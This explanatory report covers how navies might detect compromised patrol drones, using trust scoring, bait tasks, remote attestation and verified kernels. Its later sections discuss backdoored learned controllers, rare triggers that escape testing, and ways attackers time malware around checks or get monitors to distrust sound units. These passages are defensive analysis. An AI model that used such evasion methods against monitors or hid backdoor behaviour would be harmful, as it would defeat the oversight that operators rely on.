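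General Atomics and the Air Force carried out the review themselves. Both want the programme to succeed, so an outside review would add confidence, but they also had strong reasons to find the real cause, since the same fault could have destroyed more aircraft. Defense One (2026) reports that General Atomics has fixed the software problem.

YFQ-42A flights stopped for six weeks after the crash and resumed once the software had been changed, which was a suitable response to a flaw that several aircraft might share. Meanwhile, Air Force personnel continued to fly the YFQ-44A, which a different company builds. This shows the benefit of having more than one supplier. An officer with two drones of each type, rather than four of one type, could keep two on patrol after such a crash instead of having to ground them all.

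### Compromises that nobody noticed

Most of these cases became known because somebody lost an aircraft.

| Case | What brought it to light | Time until a public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The shootdown | Nearly 14 months |
| F/A-18 | The shootdown | More than 20 months |
| RQ-170 | Iran had the drone | No confirmed explanation |
| Creech malware | Security monitoring | Weeks |
| YFQ-42A | The crash | 45 days |

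Creech is the exception, and of the five incidents it most resembles a compromise that goes unnoticed. If an adversary altered drone 3 to overlook one type of boat, there might be no crash to investigate. The ship might pass safely, and the crew would record a successful patrol. If the boat did attack, investigators might blame the weather, the camera or the officer.

Secrecy and false claims distort the record further. Armed forces may conceal a successful attack to protect their methods, and adversaries may claim credit for an accident. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how well crews detect attacks, so it does not reliably show how common attacks are.

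The number of known compromises equals the total number multiplied by the chance of discovering each one. Suppose a navy has found three compromised drones. If it discovers 60 per cent of compromises, there were probably about five, but if it discovers 3 per cent, there were about 100. The three cases fit both totals equally well, so the navy needs separate evidence about what share of compromises it discovers.

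Hidden tests like those proposed for CCA crews could help estimate the share of compromises that crews discover. If testers secretly planted 20 simulated compromises and crews found five, the discovery rate would be 25 per cent, and the three real cases would suggest a total of about 12 real compromises. But with so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 49 per cent, which would put the total between about 6 and 35. Even this range may be too low, because a capable adversary would probably hide a compromise better than the testers did.

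## Simulations and robot trials of automatic detection

Researchers who simulate attacks know how many a detector missed, unlike the navy with three known compromises. Several groups have used such trials to test detectors that don't wait for the officer to become suspicious. The software compares what the units report and do, rates any unit whose reports or actions are inconsistent as less trustworthy, and may cut that unit off from the team.

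### Measuring a lack of evidence

*SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that one person can supervise about a dozen drones before situation awareness degrades. Its system lets the swarm handle clear cases itself and consults the operator only about ambiguous ones. The system relies on vacuity, a measure of how little evidence supports a judgement.

Suppose drone 3's camera software reports a 70 per cent chance that there is a boat below. That figure could rest on one blurred frame or on several minutes of clear video. SHIELD builds on a method that separates the two by counting the evidence for each possible answer. In the method's standard form, with K possible answers and a total amount of evidence E,

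vacuity = K / (K + E)

If the only answers are "boat" and "empty sea", K is 2. With no evidence, vacuity is 1. With 7 pieces of evidence for a boat and 1 for empty sea, vacuity is 2/10, or 0.2. The other 0.8 divides into a belief of 0.7 in the boat and 0.1 in the empty sea. Ten times as much evidence would reduce vacuity to about 0.02.

SHIELD uses this number to adjust trust, detect intrusions and decide when to involve a person:

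1. A drone forms a judgement from its sensors, together with a vacuity.
2. If the vacuity is high, the drone's teammates trust it less and its reports count for less.
3. A trust graph, which records how far the drones trust one another, also takes account of whether each drone behaves consistently. If a drone remains unreliable, the swarm quarantines it, which means that the others stop relying on it.
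4. Intrusion-response software contains the attack and tries to restore the drone.
5. If the case is still ambiguous, the operator receives a question with two possible answers, such as whether or not to isolate drone 3.

High vacuity means that a drone has little evidence, not that its reports are false. Fog would raise the vacuity of all four drones on the patrol. Low vacuity does not prove that reports are true, since false signals or altered software can supply plenty of evidence. Vacuity is also low when there is plenty of contradictory evidence. With 50 pieces of evidence for a boat and 50 for empty sea, it is only 2/102, although both answers are equally likely. In all these cases, detection depends on the comparison of behaviour in step 3.

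### How many flags are correct

Wasif and colleagues tested SHIELD on simulated swarms of 8 to 32 drones that flew between waypoints on surveillance missions. They simulated six classes of attack: GPS spoofing, jamming, Byzantine manipulation, replay, malware and network intrusion. SHIELD detected over 80 per cent of compromised drones with under 15 per cent false positives, and it needed 53 per cent fewer human interventions than the systems they compared it with. Mission success improved by up to 60 per cent in relative terms, which would raise a success rate of 50 per cent to 80 per cent.

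With one compromised drone among 20, these rates would produce about 0.8 correct flags and up to 2.9 false ones. The same base-rate problem made most "hijacked" verdicts wrong when real attacks were rare, and it is why SHIELD needs something between a flag and a drastic response.

An overall detection rate can also hide a weakness that an adversary would exploit. If a detector found 90 per cent of the drones hit by each of five kinds of attack but only 30 per cent of those hit by a sixth, it would still average 80 per cent across the six.

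*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* classifies SHIELD as a method that operates within the digital domain. An adversary who has altered the software on every drone may therefore also have altered the detector.

### Bait tasks for robots, software and people

SHIELD assesses units by what they do on a mission. An earlier system by some of the same researchers, *DASH* (December 2025), also gives them bait tasks to which the command centre already knows the answers. In the simulated mission, ground robots search for objects such as suspicious vehicles, an AI agent classifies their photographs, and a human analyst helps when the agent's vacuity exceeds 0.25. With five possible object types, the agent needs at least 15 pieces of evidence to classify a photograph without help.

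The analyst's opinion then counts in proportion to the agent's vacuity, which measures how much evidence is missing. If the agent has a belief of 0.5 in "truck" and a vacuity of 0.4, and the analyst puts the prior chance of a truck at 25 per cent, the final probability is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6. A compromised analyst can therefore change the result most when the agent has little evidence.

After each photograph, the command centre compares the agent's classification with the analyst's. If they agree, trust rises in the robot, the agent and the analyst, and if they disagree, trust falls in all three. When several robots photograph the same object, one that contradicts the rest loses trust. If they all disagree, they all lose it. Each member's trust is

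trust = (matching tasks + 10) / (all tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001 × t)

where t is the elapsed time, which the published procedure increases by one with each task. The last factor slowly lowers trust even in a member with a perfect record, so that everyone eventually faces a test. When trust drops below 0.3, the command centre sets a bait task. The table shows how long the formula takes to reach that point.

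| Share of tasks that match | Tasks before a bait task |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,204 |
| 90% | 1,100 |
| 50% | 530 |
| 0% | 23 |

A robot that falsified every photograph would soon face a test, but one that falsified a tenth of them would face it only about 100 tasks earlier than a sound robot. A member that passes has its trust restored to 1 and its record wiped. What happens after a failure depends on the member:

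| Team member | Bait task | Recovery | Missions out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | Photograph an object that the team has planted | Remote reinstallation of the software, with a check of cryptographic signatures | 2 |
| AI agent | Assess a simulated false detection | Inspection of its code and retraining on trusted data | 3 |
| Human analyst | Classify an image with a known answer | Replacement by a standby analyst | 5 |

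Five spare robots, three spare AI agents and standby analysts cover these absences. Reinstalling software on a sound robot wastes some time but does little other harm. Replacing an analyst after one wrong answer is harder to justify, because an honest analyst who is right 95 per cent of the time will fail one test in 20.

The command centre also adjusts how much information each member receives. If a robot's trust is 0.4, it has a 40 per cent chance of receiving a given message. This limits what a compromised robot can learn, but it also withholds information from a sound robot that has come to be distrusted.

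### When a compromised unit passes the test

A bait task works only if the compromised unit treats it like any other task. If altered software on drone 3 deleted a random tenth of its sightings, one friendly boat placed on the patrol route would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, and the officer would need 22 such boats to raise that chance to 90 per cent. If the software deleted only sightings of one type of hostile boat, friendly boats would never expose it. A backdoor would also go undetected unless the bait contained its trigger.

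*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes a similar test for drones, in which a swarm manager mixes real tasks with short probing tasks, such as a quick flight to a given place. The manager then judges the drone's behaviour, and energy use could be one clue because it rises roughly with the square of speed. Because a compromised drone may behave well during a test, the paper also proposes collecting assessments from the drone's neighbours and combining them over a longer period.

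### Why DASH reports both 80 and 60 per cent

The abstract of *DASH* reports about 80 per cent mission success under high attack rates, while its list of contributions gives 60 per cent. The figures come from different simulations. In one, the researchers raised the share of tasks that came under attack. In the other, they held that share at 0.4 and made team members easier to compromise.

| | Most frequent attacks | Most vulnerable team |
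|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks under attack | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds on a robot, the AI agent and the analyst | 30%, 10%, 5% | 60%, 40%, 20% |
| Mission success with DASH | About 70% in the discussion of results; 60% in the contributions and conclusion | Over 80% |
| Mission success with no defences | Below 10% | About 10% |

The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to a vulnerable team under moderately frequent attack. For the most frequent attacks, the paper gives two different figures for the same condition, and the fairest reading is 60 to 70 per cent.

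The most useful comparison is with a version of DASH that had no bait tasks and started recovery as soon as trust fell below 0.3. With the most vulnerable team, that version completed about 60 per cent of missions, so the bait tasks raised the completion rate by about 20 percentage points. They also increased DASH's resource use, by 20 to 30 per cent over the other versions according to the conclusion, and by about half over the undefended team in the hardest case.

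Mission success is weak evidence that the command centre found the compromised robots. In the same test, the team succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, although a robot still had about a 65 per cent chance of being compromised during a mission. A team with spare robots and several views of each object can finish its work even when many of its robots are compromised. The officer has four drones, each watching a sector alone, so there are no spares and no second view of any sector.

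The photographs were also easier to classify than those a patrol would take. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures. Its standard categories don't include people or trees, two of the five types of object in the simulation, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

### Robots that share a ledger

DASH depends on a command centre that stays sound and in contact. Drones that lose their link to the ship have to judge one another without its help. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* explains that swarms tolerate a robot's failure when it doesn't affect the others, but may fail at their task when a Byzantine robot disrupts its teammates.

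In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested a remedy on physical robots as well as in simulation. The robots shared a ledger, a record that each robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can rewrite. They estimated the fraction of nearby tiles that were white, sent their estimates to a program on the ledger, and updated their copies when they met. According to the trade publication Rocking Robots, the system rewarded robots for useful information and penalised Byzantine ones until they could no longer take part.

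A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose each robot starts with five tokens, spends one to submit an estimate, and gets that token back only if the estimate is close to the others. Nine sound robots report that 25 per cent of the tiles are white, and a Byzantine robot reports 100 per cent. A plain average would be 32.5 per cent. After five rounds, the Byzantine robot has no tokens left, so the average returns to 25 per cent. The W-MSR rule described earlier would also discard the extreme value, but without recording which robot sent it, so that robot could try again indefinitely.

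The physical trials show that real robots can maintain such a ledger while moving in and out of contact. Rocking Robots reports that the ledger needed more processing power, memory and storage, but that the robots could manage the load. The task suited the method, though, because every robot was estimating the same quantity and the program could compare their answers. If drone 3 alone watches the eastern sector, no teammate has an estimate to compare with its report of an empty sea.

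Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) describe earlier work on robot ledgers as proofs of concept, each tailored to one task and setting, and propose a general framework that designers could adapt to others. A ledger would add little for the officer while the ship can receive reports from all four drones and compare them directly. It would be more useful after a break in contact, because it would show what each drone had reported during the break and whether the other drones had stopped relying on it.

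### Drones that measure one another

A drone's position is easier to check than its report that the sea is empty, because other drones can measure its position. Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad (2019), in *Drones in Distress*, observe that many defences against spoofing only detect it, so the drone can stop using the false signals but still doesn't know its true position. In their proposal, the drone measures its distance from its neighbours and calculates its own position from theirs. This method can also identify the drone under attack.

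Suppose the officer's map gives positions in kilometres east and north of drone 1. Drone 3 reports that it is at (3, −4) but is really at (3, 4), eight kilometres further north.

| Neighbour | Reported position | Distance to drone 3 if its report is true | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | (0, 0) | 5.0 km | 5.0 km |
| Drone 2 | (6, 0) | 5.0 km | 5.0 km |
| Drone 4 | (0, 8) | 12.4 km | 5.0 km |

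Drones 1 and 2 detect no conflict, because drone 3 would be the same distance from each of them on either side of the line through them. Drone 4's measurement reveals the conflict, and if the positions of drones 1, 2 and 4 are right, drone 3 must be at (3, 4).

The same distances also fit another explanation. Drone 3 might be reporting its true position while drone 4 is really at (0, −8), 16 kilometres from the position it reports. Every distance between the drones would be the same, including drone 4's distances from drones 1 and 2. An officer could not decide between the explanations by majority, because the only conflict is between drones 3 and 4. A radar fix on either of them would show which explanation is right.

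Eldosouky and colleagues model spoofing as a game in which the operator commits to a plan and the spoofer then chooses the best reply. In their simulations, planning this way made capture less likely than the alternatives they tried. They assume that the neighbours' true positions are available, which an officer can't take for granted. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues propose a way to shift a whole swarm's apparent position without changing its shape, as in the earlier spoofing example. Only a reference outside the swarm could expose the error.

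One such reference is a network of ground receivers. Eldosouky and colleagues cite one that detected spoofing in under two seconds and located the spoofer to within about 150 metres after 15 minutes. A patrol far out at sea would be out of range of most ground stations.

Some researchers combine many such comparisons into a running estimate of trust. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025) notes that no sensor measures trust directly, so each drone infers it from whether its neighbours' data are consistent. The paper represents trust as a range of likely values instead of a single score. A drone whose reports matched 1 time out of 2 and one whose reports matched 50 times out of 100 both score 50 per cent, but the second score is much more certain. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) assesses both the robots and the objects they report. This helps when two drones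 disagree about whether a boat is there, because either a drone is unreliable or the boat does not exist.

### The drone that crashes may not be the one under attack

Drones in a swarm react to one another, so the effects of an attack can appear on a drone that was not attacked. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) studied control software that balances reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the group together. If spoofing gives drone 3 a false position, drone 3 sends that position to the other drones as if it were correct. Drone 2 then adjusts its course to keep formation with the false position, which may take it into an obstacle.

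Drone 3 flies on undamaged. Yao and colleagues point out that its position error can be too small to trigger many single-drone defences, and that an error harmless to one drone can still disrupt a neighbour. Their test software found such weaknesses in simulated swarms under both control methods they examined. They intend it to help designers find and correct a badly balanced controller before a mission.

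A detector that scores drones by how strangely they move would probably identify drone 2 as faulty, and so would an officer who saw the crash. The trust system might then quarantine or downgrade drone 2, which was only affected by the error, and rely more heavily on the source of the error.

Investigators could look for the real cause by rerunning drone 2's control software with the positions that the ship's radar recorded for its neighbours. If drone 2 would then have avoided the obstacle, the fault lay in the position reports it received, and replacing one neighbour's position at a time would show which report mattered. The ship would need to have stored both the radar tracks and the messages between the drones. During a flight, the officer could make a rougher check by inspecting the neighbours of any drone that swerves, as well as the drone itself.

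### Attacks that the designers chose

The simulated adversaries are simpler than real ones. In DASH, each attack on a given kind of team member succeeds with a fixed probability, no matter how often the team has used the same defence. The researchers list adaptive adversaries and trials with real robots and operators as future work.

In an abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), Kristijan Lazeski and colleagues report that many common datasets for detecting intrusions in cars contain only simple, easily recognised attacks. Detectors trained on them tended to learn quirks of the data, so a high score did not show that they would stop a practical attacker. The results are preliminary and cover one type of detector. At the same conference, researchers tested four drone intrusion detectors against an attacker that adapted during flight. The attacker usually triggered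 no alarm.

Simple attacks are still useful because a detector that fails against them will not do better against a capable adversary. Comparing two versions of one system under the same attacks can also show what a component adds, as the DASH trials without bait tasks did. The absolute rates, such as SHIELD's 80 per cent, are much less likely to hold against a capable adversary.

### Questions for an operator who was never tested

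DASH's human analyst is simulated, with a 5 per cent chance of falling to an attack in the standard setting. The simulated analyst doesn't get tired or resent being tested. Real analysts who discovered that some of their images were traps might become more careful or start to treat every unusual image as a trap.

SHIELD's reduction in interventions has a similar limit, because asking the operator less often does not make the answers more accurate. The system is designed to consult the operator only in ambiguous cases, which are presumably harder than the average warning in the Duke experiment, where participants were right about 81 per cent of the time. A question with two possible answers takes little time, but unless the operator can also see the evidence and an independent channel, the answer may just repeat the software's suspicion.

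Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, had people review drone intrusions after the event with either a dashboard or a chat interface built on a language model. Participants found the chat interface more useful but were less inclined to keep to their own judgement when they should have (lower appropriate self-reliance). Because the reviews took place after the incident, the study is only indirect evidence about an officer in the middle of a patrol.

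### Turning the trust system against sound drones

A team that wrongly quarantines a drone loses the use of it, even if nothing else goes wrong. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 15 per cent would give a team with three sound drones a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one. If a team of four wrongly excludes one drone, the remaining three are too few, under the earlier bound, to guarantee agreement if even one of them is Byzantine. If the quarantine also silences the drone, its reports can no longer help to clear it.

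An adversary could cause such mistakes on purpose by jamming a properly working drone or obscuring its camera. This would deprive the drone of evidence, which would raise its vacuity and could lower its teammates' trust in it. Such interference may be much easier than taking control of a drone.

DASH gives some protection against this, even though each disagreement counts against everyone involved. Suppose one compromised robot out of five sends photographs so ambiguous that the AI agent and the analyst disagree about all of them. The agent's agreement rate would be 80 per cent, so its bait task would come after about 980 tasks instead of 1,204. The robot's agreement rate would be zero, so it would face a test after 23 photographs, long before the agent did. A compromised analyst would be harder to isolate, because trust in the agent would fall along with trust in the analyst. Bait tasks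 could then distinguish between the two, whereas the version without baits would start recovery for both.

The officer could limit the damage by making quarantine gradual. The swarm might immediately stop acting on drone 3's reports, while the officer still sees them, marked as doubtful, and compares them with radar. The drone could keep flying a route where a false report would do little harm. Software could isolate one drone without approval but need the officer's approval to isolate any more, so that an adversary could not empty the patrol by discrediting the drones one by one.

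## Laboratory tests: checking the software and the learned controller

If the swarm quarantines drone 3, more reports from the drone cannot clear it, because they come from the software in doubt. The officer could instead request proof of which software the drone holds, a check engineers call remote attestation. This check relies on a small part of the drone's computer that the rest of its software cannot alter, so an adversary who controls the telemetry does not automatically control the answer.

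### How remote attestation works

Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)*, describe the exchange for small networked devices. On drone 3 it would have four steps:

1. The ship's computer sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. A protected part of the drone's computer measures the software. It runs the contents of program memory through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short value that changes if the data change.
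3. The protected part combines the measurement with the challenge, signs the result with a secret key that no other software on the drone can read, and sends it to the ship.
4. The ship's computer checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, which is what the approved software should produce.

Without a fresh challenge for each check, an adversary could record the intact software's reply, alter the software, and send the recording at the next check.

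The measurement takes time because the drone must read all of its program memory. Frolikov and colleagues cite a small chip running at 8 megahertz that needs about 450 milliseconds to measure 4 kilobytes. At that rate, it would need about 7 seconds to measure 64 kilobytes, the most that chips of this kind usually hold. A drone's main computer is much faster but also holds far more software.

Two chip designs avoid rereading the memory. RATA's hardware records when the program memory last changed, and no software can alter the record. The drone only has to report that time in its signed reply. If the last change was the crew's own installation, the software is still what they installed. CASU's hardware restarts the device on any attempt to change the program other than an approved update. With either design, the 8-megahertz chip produced its reply in about 30 milliseconds. Both require changes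 to the chip, so a navy could not add them to an existing drone with a software update.

### Checking the whole team

Checking the drones one after another can miss tampering that happens between checks. Suppose drone 1 passes at 14:00, an adversary alters its software at 14:01, and drone 2 passes at 14:02. The ship would then have passing results for both drones, even though drone 1 is no longer sound. Frolikov and colleagues propose a system called TRAIN, in which the request specifies when to measure. The drones forward the request to each other, wait, and all measure their software at that time.

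The drones also need to know that a request comes from the ship, because false requests would waste their time. TRAIN uses a hash chain for this. The ship picks a secret number x₀ and applies a hash function H to it again and again:

H(x₀) = x₁, H(x₁) = x₂, and so on up to xₘ

Before take-off, every drone receives xₘ. The ship's first request contains xₘ₋₁, and a drone accepts it if H(xₘ₋₁) equals xₘ. The next request contains xₘ₋₂, which an adversary cannot work out in advance because H is practically impossible to reverse. A drone that has missed two requests applies H two extra times to catch up.

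In simulations with 10 to 1,000,000 devices, a check took 343 milliseconds regardless of the number of devices, as long as each was in direct contact with the verifier. When the devices formed a chain, the time grew in proportion to the chain's length. These figures exclude the time the verifier needs to examine the replies, which should be short for four drones.

Frequent checks also use radio capacity. If a request and its reply take 200 bytes together, and the radio carries 250 kilobits per second, the rate in the simulations, then checking four drones every two seconds would use about 1 per cent of the capacity. Checking 150 vehicles at the same interval would use almost half. Some systems reduce the traffic by having each device check its neighbours and pass on a combined result, but this gives the devices more work. In SEDA, the first system of this kind, the device that starts the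 process needs almost a minute on an 8-megahertz chip.

Designers disagree widely about how often to check a device's software. *ESAU* (2026), a proposal for large networks of small devices, repeats attestation every 30 to 60 minutes. The attestation tool Keylime defaults to every two seconds, which *ESAU* considers hard to meet in a large network. With checks 30 minutes apart, a drone flying at 50 metres per second would cover 90 kilometres between them.

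Malware can run between checks and restore the original software before the next one. If it is active for five minutes at a random time, a check every 30 minutes has a one-in-six chance of catching it. An adversary who knows the schedule can avoid every check, so the ship should vary the timing. RATA's record is a better remedy because restoring the software is itself a change, which the hardware records.

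### What a correct reply leaves open

Attestation detects only one of the five ways in which a drone can go wrong.

| What is wrong with drone 3 | Would attestation reveal it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | Usually not | A broken part or an old bug leaves the approved software unchanged |
| False sensor input | No | Sound software is computing a position from false signals |
| Hijacked command link | No | Sound software is obeying orders that it takes for the officer's |
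| Altered software | Yes, if the measurement covers the altered part while the change is in place | The measurement differs from the reference value |
| Backdoored controller | No | The backdoor is part of the approved version |

A correct reply still helps the officer choose a response. If radar shows drone 3 to be eight kilometres from its reported position but the drone passes attestation, altered software becomes less likely and spoofing more likely. The officer then has better reason to order the drone home on a compass heading, an order that a drone running altered software might ignore.

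An adversary can also misuse a program without changing it, by making the computer run its instructions in the wrong order. Measuring program memory would not reveal this. Frolikov and colleagues mention DIAT, a system built on the drone autopilot PX4 that also attests the path a program took. It takes 835 milliseconds per report on a 168-megahertz processor.

The approved software may itself be faulty or compromised. The YFQ-42A that crashed in April 2026 would presumably have passed attestation on the runway, because its faulty autopilot was the one its makers installed. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, list tampering during production, distribution and updates among the threats to drones, and warn that it may be hard to detect once a drone is on a mission. If an adversary alters an update before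 the navy calculates the reference value, a drone running that update will match the value. Two separate teams could build the software from the same source code and compare the results, which would expose tampering in one team's tools but not in the shared source code.

A missing reply is ambiguous. In TRAIN, malware cannot suppress a reply, because the protected part of the device controls the radio. But an adversary can jam the link, and the design does not cover that. It also excludes physical attacks, such as extracting the secret key from a captured device. A navy that loses drones near an adversary would have to consider such attacks.

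### Software that contains a break-in

Attestation identifies the software but does not show how well it resists attack. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme addressed this with mathematical proof, which covers every input a program could receive, not just those tried in testing.

The core of the design was seL4, a microkernel, or very small program that controls what the other programs on a computer can reach. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers could hijack an undefended drone through flaws in its network software. A proof shows that seL4 keeps programs separate, so a flaw in the network software does not give an attacker access to the flight controls. The researchers also wrote an autopilot that accepted only authenticated commands in the correct format, but few drone makers adopted it.

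HACMS tested its methods on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. By the programme's own account, an attacking team had six weeks with the helicopter's computer and began with access to one compartment, which ran less critical software such as the camera's. The attackers failed to break out of that compartment or disrupt the flight controls.

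This was a demanding test, because a real adversary would first have to break in. It does not show that another team using other methods would fail. The proof holds only if the hardware works as the researchers assumed. Containment also protects the drone's flight more than its mission. If an adversary took over the camera's compartment on drone 3, the drone could stay on its patrol line but report an empty sea while a hostile boat passed below.

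### Blocking valid commands that do harm

The HACMS design would accept a harmful command if it was authentic and correctly written. An adversary who controlled the ground station could, for example, order a climbing drone to open its parachute. Amorim and colleagues call such commands stealthy attacks, although they don't involve hiding from a residual monitor. They combined seL4 with a monitor called DATUM, which checks every command against a set of rules before the autopilot receives it. seL4's separate compartments stop an adversary who has compromised the network software from bypassing the monitor.

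The check runs on the drone, so it covers the case where the officer's own computer is compromised. The researchers tested rules against three kinds of harmful command: settings that are acceptable separately but dangerous together, a parachute order given at the wrong moment, and a list of waypoints whose length differs from the number announced.

The third problem has happened without an adversary. A drone pilot re-sent some waypoints, received errors and uploaded a second mission. Partway through the new mission, the drone began to fly something like the old one because it had stored the failed uploads. An officer who saw this could easily suspect a hijacking.

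The monitor detected all three attacks. The table shows the protection's overhead on two widely used autopilots, each flying a simulated circuit of 25 waypoints.

| Protection | ArduPilot: delay per message | ArduPilot: memory | PX4: delay per message | PX4: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 ms | 39 MB | 1.0 ms | 90 MB |
| Separate compartments | 3.8 ms | 71 MB | 6.7 ms | 121 MB |
| Compartments and monitor | 4.1 ms | 85 MB | 6.9 ms | 135 MB |

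The extra delay is small for an officer's purposes. A drone at 50 metres per second flies about 30 centimetres in the extra 6 milliseconds that PX4 needed, and the increase for ArduPilot is within measurement uncertainty. Memory use is the bigger drawback, since ArduPilot needed more than twice as much. Amorim and colleagues expect similar results on physical drones, but they tested only simulated ones.

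The perfect detection score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers wrote the rules with these three attacks in mind. A new attack would need a new rule. Rules can also block useful actions. The paper's example is a skilled operator who opens a parachute early to avoid a head-on crash. No general rule would stop an adversary who used the officer's computer to send drone 3 eight kilometres north, because an officer might well give that order.

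### A controller that was compromised from the start

Attestation and separate compartments do not show how a learned controller will behave. Such a controller is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the network tries actions in a simulator, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour actions that earn a higher score. No programmer writes down what the network should do in each situation, so an inspector cannot find this out by reading the code.

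An adversary who can influence the training can add a backdoor. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plan2Cleanse* that developers increasingly take trained controllers from outside suppliers to save money, and often cannot see the weights or the training data. The backdoor's trigger may be a single pattern in the sensor data, or a sequence of events lasting tens or hundreds of time steps, such as another vehicle's movements. A drone with a backdoor still passes attestation, because its weights are exactly the ones the crew installed.

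### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Testers could fly the drone in many simulated missions and look for wrong actions. As with bait tasks, this works only if the trigger appears. If it appears in a share p of missions, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

chance of missing the trigger = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in one mission in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it will not appear in any of 1,000 tests. The trigger appears once per 1,000 tests on average, but some sets of 1,000 contain it two or three times and others not at all.

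| How often the trigger appears | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mission in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 mission in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 mission in 100,000 | 99% | About 300,000 |
| Never in the testers' simulator | 100% | No number is enough |

If each test were a one-hour flight, 2,995 tests would take 125 days of continuous flying. The lower rows are also more realistic, because the adversary chooses the trigger and has every reason to pick one that testers will not produce by accident.

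A clean test record reduces suspicion less than the number of tests suggests. Suppose the navy initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the controller has a backdoor that would be triggered, on average, in one test out of 1,000. After 1,000 tests without a wrong action, the chance is still about 0.4 per cent. This assumes that testers recognise a wrong action when they see it, which is doubtful if the drone merely fails to report one boat.

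### Searching for the trigger

Chen and colleagues replace random tests with a guided search. Their program controls another vehicle in a simulator and looks for the sequence of moves that makes the suspect controller perform worst. It builds up sequences by concentrating on moves that lowered the controller's score while still exploring others. It then replays each promising sequence to confirm that it reliably causes the failure. The program needs no access to the controller's weights.

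The researchers tested the method on simulated robots that race an opponent and on the controller of a simulated mobile-phone network. Each search could use up to 1,000 simulated runs. The table shows how often a search found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second network to look for triggers.

| Backdoored controller | Random tests | PolicyCleanse | Guided search |
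|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Two-legged robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, backdoor responds almost every time | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The random tests fit the earlier calculation well. On the four-legged robot, they missed the trigger 41 per cent of the time, as expected if it appears about once in 1,100 runs. On the two-legged robot, they found the trigger 3 per cent of the time, which corresponds to it appearing roughly once in 33,000 runs.

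The guided search is a large improvement, and it found no triggers in controllers without a backdoor. But when a backdoor rarely responded, the search still missed it more than a quarter of the time. If every search had the same independent chance of success, a second one would cut the misses to 7 per cent. Repeating the search will help less if some backdoors are harder to find than others, and the results for backdoors that rarely responded varied a good deal.

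The method also depends on a simulator that can reproduce the trigger. If the trigger for drone 3 were a feature of a real coastline that the simulator leaves out, no search would find it. The program detects a trigger by a drop in the controller's score, so a backdoor that made the drone overlook one type of boat would show up only if the testers had included such boats and counted the misses.

Once the search has found a trigger, the same program can protect the controller during use. It checks for moves similar to the trigger, simulates several alternative actions and chooses the best. With the trigger present, the two-legged robot won 34.7 per cent of its races without protection and 53.3 per cent with it. A robot without a backdoor won 47.0 per cent, so the extra planning probably improved the protected robot's play in general as well as countering the backdoor. On the four-legged robot,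 the earlier method restored more of the lost performance than this one.

### Monitoring the controller's choices

Testers may never find the trigger, so Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look for its effect while the controller is running. At each step, a controller of this kind gives a probability to every available action. Their program first records the usual probabilities in clean runs, then calculates how far the current ones differ:

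drift = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of ((current probability − usual probability) / usual variation)²

Suppose drone 3 can turn left, fly straight or turn right. On patrol it usually gives these actions probabilities of 5, 90 and 5 per cent, which vary by about 2, 4 and 2 percentage points. If it now gives them 4, 92 and 4 per cent, the drift is about 0.4. If it gives them 15, 80 and 5 per cent, the drift is 15.6, although flying straight is still by far the most likely action. The program can therefore react before the drone does anything visibly wrong.

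The program scores a whole run by combining the average drift with the share of unusual values. On four Atari video games, the area under the curve, a standard measure of detection, was above 0.90, so a randomly chosen backdoored run would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than nine times out of ten.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5 per cent of clean runs set it off. If four drones each flew five patrols a day, the officer could expect about one false alarm a day.

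When the drift stays high for five steps in a row, the program starts replacing some of the controller's actions. In the game Breakout, an active backdoor cut the average score from 445 to 33, and the program raised it to 518. Running the program made 1,000 games take about 18 per cent longer.

For a drone, the alarm would be more useful to the officer than the correction. The program corrects an action by substituting the one that was most common at the same point in earlier clean runs, without checking that the situation is the same. This can work in a game that repeats itself, but a patrol drone that repeated its usual action for the twelfth minute might turn into the path of another aircraft.

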